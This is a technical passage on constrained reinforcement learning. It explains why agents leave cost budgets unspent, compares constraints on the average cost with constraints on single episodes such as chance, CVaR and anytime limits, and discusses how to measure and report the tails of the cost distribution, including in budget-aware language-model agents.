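Some methods build a margin into the objective. A log-barrier method adds log(slack)/t to the reward, a term that falls without limit as the slack approaches zero. With a budget of 4 and a slack of s, for s up to 2, the robot's best reward is 9 − 0.5s. The method therefore maximises:

9 − 0.5s + log(s)/t

The maximum is at s = 2/t, so for t = 20 the slack is 0.1 and the lost reward is 0.05. On a straight stretch of the frontier, the slack is 1/(λt) and the loss is 1/t, so the method leaves more budget unspent where extra budget would add less reward. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) gives this same loss as the upper limit for a single policy update with this barrier. If the barrier is causing the slack, doubling t should halve it.

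Other methods check only whether the policy is feasible. CRPO, for example, takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost otherwise. Fan and colleagues call such conditions one-sided because policies far below the limit and exactly at it both pass, so the check does not determine how much of the budget to use.

The average cost then depends on the step sizes. Suppose the limit is 4, each reward step raises the cost by 0.2, and each cost step lowers it by 1. The cost climbs from 3.2 to 4.2, drops back to 3.2 and starts again, averaging 3.7. Smaller cost steps would bring the average closer to 4. An operator can check for this pattern by plotting which kind of step the algorithm takes at each update. If it takes only reward steps and the cost still does not rise, something other than the feasibility rule is keeping the cost down.

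### Stalled learning

An agent also leaves budget unspent when it stalls, meaning that it has learned to avoid hazards and little else. This happened to PPO-Lagrangian in the six-legged walking task. Its PID version, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO also stalled there, earning rewards of 0.1 or less at costs between 1.1 and 1.6. The clearest sign of stalling is a reward close to what the agent would earn by doing nothing.

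The usual remedy is to let the agent learn the task before the cost limit takes full effect. Ma and colleagues start with a loose budget and alternate between maximising reward within the current budget and minimising cost without losing the reward already gained. A further stage moves the policy towards the intended budget. They report higher rewards than common methods at the same budget on Safety-Gymnasium and four-legged walking tasks. Their method allows violations during training, which rules it out for a robot that learns among people.

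Tomilin and colleagues took the simpler approach of starting constrained training from an unconstrained PPO policy. On the hardest level of the hazard-path task, where agents trained directly had left much of the budget unused, this helped agents use more of the budget and earn more reward. On a robot-arm task, however, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit when started this way.

### The boundary-seeking experiment

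Fan and colleagues designed their method, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), to remove this kind of slack. Each update has two parts. One raises the reward while leaving the cost unchanged to first order, and the other moves the cost towards the limit from above or below, with a strength proportional to the gap.

BSPG earned a higher reward than CRPO and ESPO on SafetyPointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. ESPO chooses its updates according to how the reward and cost gradients relate. BSPG kept its cost near the limit, whereas CRPO and ESPO settled at costs well below it.

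The comparison covers one task, and Fan and colleagues do not claim that the ranking holds elsewhere. They also left out Lagrangian methods, whose multiplier would normally decrease while the cost is below the limit. In CRAX's version of the task, which has more goals and denser hazards, CRPO finished at a cost of 24.8 under a limit of 25, so its rule does not always leave much of the budget unspent. The comparison also does not separate the benefit of spending more budget from the benefit of BSPG's reward-improving part.

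Their main measure, the absolute gap between cost and limit, also needs careful interpretation, because a policy that exceeds the limit by 2 gets the same score as one that stays 2 below it.

### How much reward the slack could buy

Theory gives a more precise account of when unspent budget is worth something. Let s be the slack, g_r and g_c the gradients of reward and cost with respect to the network's weights, and β a fraction between 0 and 1. Proposition 4.5 of Fan and colleagues considers a step along the cost gradient that aims to use a fraction β of the slack. To first order:

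new slack ≈ (1 − β) s

gain in reward ≈ β s ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

Here ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is the inner product of the gradients. It has to be positive, meaning that a small step that raises the cost along its gradient also raises the reward. The slack must also be small enough for the first-order estimates to hold:

s < (2 / (Lβ)) × min{ (1 − β) ‖g_c‖² / β, ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ }

L bounds how quickly the gradients change. Under both conditions, the new policy earns strictly more and is still strictly feasible.

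Suppose the budget is 4 and the robot takes B on every trip. Its only adjustable weight is the probability p of taking C instead. Its reward is 8 + 2p and its cost is 2 + 4p, so the gradients are 2 and 4 and the ratio in the formula is 8/16 = 0.5. The slack is 2, so using half of it should raise the reward by 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The step raises p to 0.25, which gives a reward of 8.5 and a cost of 3, as predicted.

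The ratio can also be negative. If the budget is 7 and a robot that takes C can only shift trips to the slow detour D, the ratio is −3, so the robot should leave the remaining unit of budget unspent.

The proposition is local, which limits its use as a diagnosis. In a stalled softmax policy that almost always takes A, both gradients are very small, so the guarantee covers only a tiny step even though a much better policy exists. A negative inner product does not prove that a policy is optimal either, because some other change to the weights might raise the reward. Fan and colleagues warn that the size of the gap to the limit is not a general measure of lost reward.

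### Is slack waste?

Fan and colleagues treat unspent budget as reward that the agent could recover, provided the gradients are aligned. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements saturate at the threshold. If so, leaving budget unspent has no benefit, and any reward given up to do it is a pure loss.

Ray and colleagues' own rules for comparing agents fit this view poorly. When two agents both satisfy the constraint and earn the same reward, they rank the one with the lower cost rate higher. They count all costs, including those below the threshold, because they argue that equal sums of cost typically carry equal safety risk. If that is right, reducing cost below the threshold still makes an agent safer. Part of the difference arises because the cost rate covers all of training, and harm done during training is real even if the final policy is acceptable.

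A stronger reason to leave budget unspent is that the saturation argument assumes the threshold and the cost estimate are both correct. If the policy's cost is underestimated, slack keeps the true cost within the limit as long as the error is no larger than the slack. Slack also helps if the designer has set the limit too high. BSPG has neither protection, and it estimates the gap to the limit with a cost critic and a correction from recent episodes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

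The reward lost to this protection is the multiplier λ times the slack. With a budget of 4, a robot that keeps a slack of 0.5 earns 8.75 instead of 9. That loss is reasonable if the learner could plausibly underestimate the cost by 0.5, but wasteful if stopwatch measurements have already confirmed the estimate to within 0.05.

Accidental slack is poor protection, however, because its size is unrelated to the likely error. A slowly falling multiplier provides a margin only until it finishes falling, and a stalled agent may start using the rest of its budget as soon as somebody fixes its exploration. An operator who wants a margin of 0.5 should set the training budget to 3.5 and try to get the agent to use all of it.

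### An order for the checks

1. Run without the constraint, using more than one algorithm. If the most rewarding policy costs less than d, some slack is expected. If the constrained agent still earns clearly less than that policy, its training has failed anyway.
2. Inspect λ. If it is falling, continue training. If it is zero, look for stalled learning or another constraint. If it is positive and steady while the reported cost is below d, the update is probably using a different, higher cost estimate.
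3. Measure the cost again on fresh episodes, with the policy acting as it will in use.
4. Raise d and retrain. If the cost is 20 under a limit of 25 and 30 under a limit of 35, the learner probably overestimates by a constant 5. Costs of 20 and 28 would suggest an estimate that is 25% too high. If neither cost nor reward moves, the budget is not what limits the agent, unless it may use only deterministic policies and the increase was too small to reach the next one.

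## Checking single episodes when the average sits at the limit

A policy can meet an average budget exactly and still exceed it in many individual episodes, even if the learner's cost estimates are perfect. Under the delivery robot's best policy, half of the trips cost 2 and half cost 6, which averages to the budget of 4.

The share of trips that exceed the budget can be far from half. With a budget of 2.1, the robot takes C on only 2.5% of trips, but each of those exceeds the budget by 3.9. With a budget of 5.9, it takes C on 97.5% of trips, and each of those exceeds the budget by 0.1.

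*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a more skewed example, in which 90 episodes cost 0 and 10 cost 100. The average is 10, so the policy would exactly meet a budget of 10 even though one episode in ten costs ten times that much. One in ten is the largest possible share of episodes at ten times the average or more, because Markov's inequality states that if costs are never negative, at most one episode in k can cost k times the average or more.

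The usual multiplier update cannot correct this because it depends only on the average, so it responds the same way to a policy that costs exactly 10 every time. A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may not help either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. As the paper points out, this does not limit the cost of each trajectory.

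### Constraints on single episodes

Let X be the total cost of one episode and c_t the cost at step t. There are several ways to limit individual episodes:

- A chance constraint limits how often an episode may exceed the budget: Pr(X > d) ≤ δ.
- A tail-risk constraint limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes: CVaR_α(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, X − ν)] / α } ≤ d.
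- An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget throughout: Pr(c₀ + … + c_t ≤ d for every t) = 1. An almost-sure constraint requires this only of the final total.
- A peak-cost constraint limits the cost of each step: Pr(c_t ≤ b for every t) = 1.

Anytime and almost-sure constraints are equivalent if costs are never negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it uses, with refuelling as a negative cost. The car cannot run on fuel it will buy later, so the running total must be checked throughout the episode, not only at the end.

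For the robot, with a limit of 4 and both δ and α set to 10%, the best policies are:

| Constraint | Best policy | Reward | Average cost | Trips above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 4 | 50% B, 50% C | 9 | 4 | 50% |
| At most 10% of trips above 4 | 90% B, 10% C | 8.2 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Worst tenth averages at most 4 | 95% B, 5% C | 8.1 | 2.2 | 5% |
| No trip above 4 | B | 8 | 2 | 0% |

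### Whether the best policy uses the full allowance

A chance constraint requires the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d to be at most δ, and the mixing proof still works. This probability is the average of a number that is 1 when an episode's cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise. Choosing randomly between two policies at the start of each episode therefore gives a weighted average of their violation rates, with weights equal to the probabilities of choosing each policy. If every reward-maximising policy exceeds d with probability greater than δ, the best permitted policy exceeds it with probability exactly δ.

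However, a chance constraint ignores the size of a violation. If the robot had another route with a reward of 11 and a cost of 1,000, it would take that route instead of C in the 10% of episodes that are allowed to exceed the limit.

CVaR, the average cost over the worst episodes, accounts for how large those costs are. An optimal constrained policy also reaches the CVaR limit when every policy that maximises reward without the constraint exceeds it. If costs are bounded, mixing in a tiny share of a more rewarding policy raises CVaR only slightly, so any policy below the limit can be improved without exceeding it.

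Convexity fails, though, because a mixture of two policies that meet the limit can break it. Suppose the worst tenth of trips may average at most 4. One policy always costs 4, while another costs 8 on 5% of trips and nothing otherwise, so the worst tenth averages 4 under either policy. In an even mixture, the worst tenth consists of the 2.5% of all trips that cost 8 and another 7.5% that cost 4, which averages 5.

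This can make a fixed penalty useless. In the robot's tail-risk problem, the best permitted reward is 8.1, but the minimum of the dual problem is 9, at λ = 0.5. With that penalty, always taking B and always taking C both score 7, while the best permitted policy scores 6.1. No other value of λ makes that policy the best choice either. Fixing ν first solves this, because the problem then becomes an ordinary one with an average budget. With ν = 2, the average excess over 2 must be at most 0.2, so the robot takes C on 5% of trips. The learner then has to search for the best ν.

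As with the earlier limit on single trips, an anytime constraint allows no mixture that includes C. McMahan and Zhu prove that randomising never helps here. They also show that the problem includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each step offers the agent an item, with the reward as its value and the cost as its weight. A knapsack often has room left when no further item fits, and an agent can leave part of its budget unspent for the same reason.

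The best reward can also jump when the limit changes slightly. The robot earns 8 under any per-trip limit from 2 to just below 6, and 10 once the limit reaches 6, so a multiplier would not be a useful measure of how much reward a higher limit adds.

A longer accounting period can recover most of the lost reward. Suppose the operator limits the total cost of a ten-trip shift to 41. The robot can take B five times and C five times on every shift, for a total of 40, which leaves only 1 unit unused. The average reward is 9 per trip, the same as under the average budget of 4. The longer period helps only if the harm adds up over a shift. If a single trip at a cost of 6 is unacceptable, the limit has to apply to each trip.

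A strict peak-cost constraint also leaves no room for mixing. It forbids any action that could lead to a step cost above b, and the highest cost among the remaining actions may be well below b. The argument is different when the limit applies to the expected peak. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent can stop for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expected peak may be at most 0.4. Among policies with a fixed probability of stopping, the best stops with probability 0.2 at each step. It meets the limit exactly and earns 25.7, but the dual value is 64.8. (The printed proof has a sign error in the multiplier, which should be 152, but the gap is correct.)

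The gap closes if the agent can make one random choice at the start and remember it. Continuing forever earns 80 with a peak of 0.5, and stopping immediately earns 4 with a peak of 0. An agent that continues forever with probability 0.8, and otherwise stops immediately, earns 64.8 on average with an expected peak of 0.4. The mixing argument therefore carries over to expected peaks, but only for agents with enough memory.

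### Remembering the cost so far

To control the total cost of an episode, an agent usually has to know how much cost it has already accumulated. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets policies depend on information about the trajectory as well as the current state.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, illustrate the problem with two paths that cross inside a hazard. Suppose one path costs 3 before the crossing and 1 after it, and the other costs 1 before and 3 after, so each costs 4 in total. If a robot starts on each path half the time and tosses a separate fair coin at the crossing to decide which path to follow from there, its average cost is still 4, but a quarter of its trips cost 6. Sootla and colleagues argue that tracking the remaining budget is often crucial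 under an average constraint too. In this example, tracking it would not change the average, so any benefit under that constraint would have to come from easier training.

The same group's earlier method, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), gives the agent its remaining budget as an extra input. The method subtracts each step's cost from this budget and replaces the task reward with a penalty once the budget falls below zero. The group tested policies from five seeds on 100 episodes each. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, every episode shown for Sauté RL stayed within the budget, whereas CPO and three Lagrangian methods all had episodes that exceeded it.

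A second task, with a double pendulum, shows that the spread can occur even in a deterministic environment. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO favoured performance from some starting positions and safety from others, so the average was within the budget but many episodes exceeded it. Sootla and colleagues also tested their own agent on this task with the remaining budget removed from its input. Without this information, the agent left much of its budget unspent and performed worse.

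Their method does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit in harder tasks. On a Safety Gym navigation task, a few of its episodes exceeded the limit, although the average-cost methods exceeded it much more often.

### How large the tails are in practice

Tetteh and Fleming measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and 100 test episodes per trained policy. These averages ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these agents also exceeded the budget across all episodes, so their results don't isolate the case where the overall average is within budget but single episodes are not. CPO is a clearer example on one task, where its cost averaged 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth. On a block-pushing task, their own method, OQ-SAC, averaged 20 overall and 204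 in the worst tenth.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on the first navigation task, including one based on Sauté RL. None of the 17 policies they compared brought the tail average within the budget, and stronger penalties mostly destroyed the reward. On running tasks, even an ordinary Lagrangian method could meet the tail limit if it trained with a lower average budget, such as 5 or 10 instead of 25, though they tested this with only one seed. They suggest that tails are controllable when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. But some method controlled the tail on every running task, and none did on any navigation task, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference.

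An algorithm can also penalise the tail of the cost distribution during training. WCSAC, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2021, penalises an estimate of CVaR instead of the expected cost. The original version assumes normally distributed costs, so for α = 10% the estimate is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. In the skewed example, this gives about 63, while the true tail average is 100. A later version learns the quantiles of the cost distribution instead.

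Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya point out in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) that WCSAC's multiplier also follows its critic's estimate, so the penalty stays too low when the critic underestimates the tail. When Tetteh and Fleming ran the original version with a fixed multiplier, it met the tail limit on every seed in two of four running tasks. On one of those two, its average reward was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC.

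An episode's total cost also does not show how the cost accumulated. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) shows two trajectories with similar totals, one with 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most 3. Its metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), divides the longest unsafe run in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch and averages over batches. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker use EMCC to judge safety during training because they consider a long stay in a hazard worse than several brief touches.

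EMCC does not distinguish severe steps from mild ones. Because it takes the maximum, it also tends to rise with the number of episodes in a batch. Eckel and colleagues used at least ten episodes per batch for two of their algorithms and one for the other three, so comparisons between the two groups need care.

### Budgets for individual requests to a language model

People who give a language-model agent a budget usually want it to stay within that budget on their own request. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an expected-cost constraint does not directly express this and can hide frequent violations. Pooling requests with different budgets makes this problem worse. If half of the requests allow 10 steps and half allow 30, an agent that always takes 15 stays below the average budget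 of 20, but it exceeds the limit on every 10-step request.

Lamb and colleagues instead set a separate chance constraint for each budget b:

Pr(X > b | the budget is b) ≤ δ

Researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks by writing code, with limits on steps, tokens or calls to outside software. The prompt gave the total and remaining budget at every turn. Even with this information, the larger model, before training, kept to its token budget in fewer than half of the episodes.

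Training with penalties for overspending helped considerably. A reward of −1 for any overspending generally gave the best compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for a reward of zero. A method that combined a learned weight on violations with a penalty for their size came closest, at 2.9 points.

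No method complied perfectly in every setting, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff. But a cutoff during training is a poor substitute for learning to stop. It forces every training episode to comply, so we cannot tell from the training record whether the agent would stop by itself.

### What to report beside the mean

An operator should report both the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget d and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, because either number can look good when the other is bad. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's single-seed tests, 6% of episodes exceeded the budget of 25, but the worst tenth averaged 116. In another, 10% exceeded the budget, but the worst tenth averaged 41.

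The standard error of the measured share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of independent episodes. If 52 of the robot's 100 test trips exceed the budget, the share is 52% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The formula gives zero when no episode exceeds the budget, even though the true rate may not be zero. After 100 episodes with no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence.

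Tail averages need more data because they depend on few episodes. With 100 episodes, the worst tenth contains only ten. In the skewed example, the true tail average is 100, but the estimate is 70 if only seven high-cost episodes occur. The estimate averages about 88 across such tests and is 70 or lower in about a fifth of them. Resampling the episodes can give a rough interval, but it cannot account for rare, high-cost episodes that did not occur in the test.

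A report should give separate results for the policy from each training run, since an operator deploys only one of them. On one running task, OQ-SAC's tail average over five seeds was 10.7, well within the budget of 25, but one of the five policies had a tail average of 28.3.
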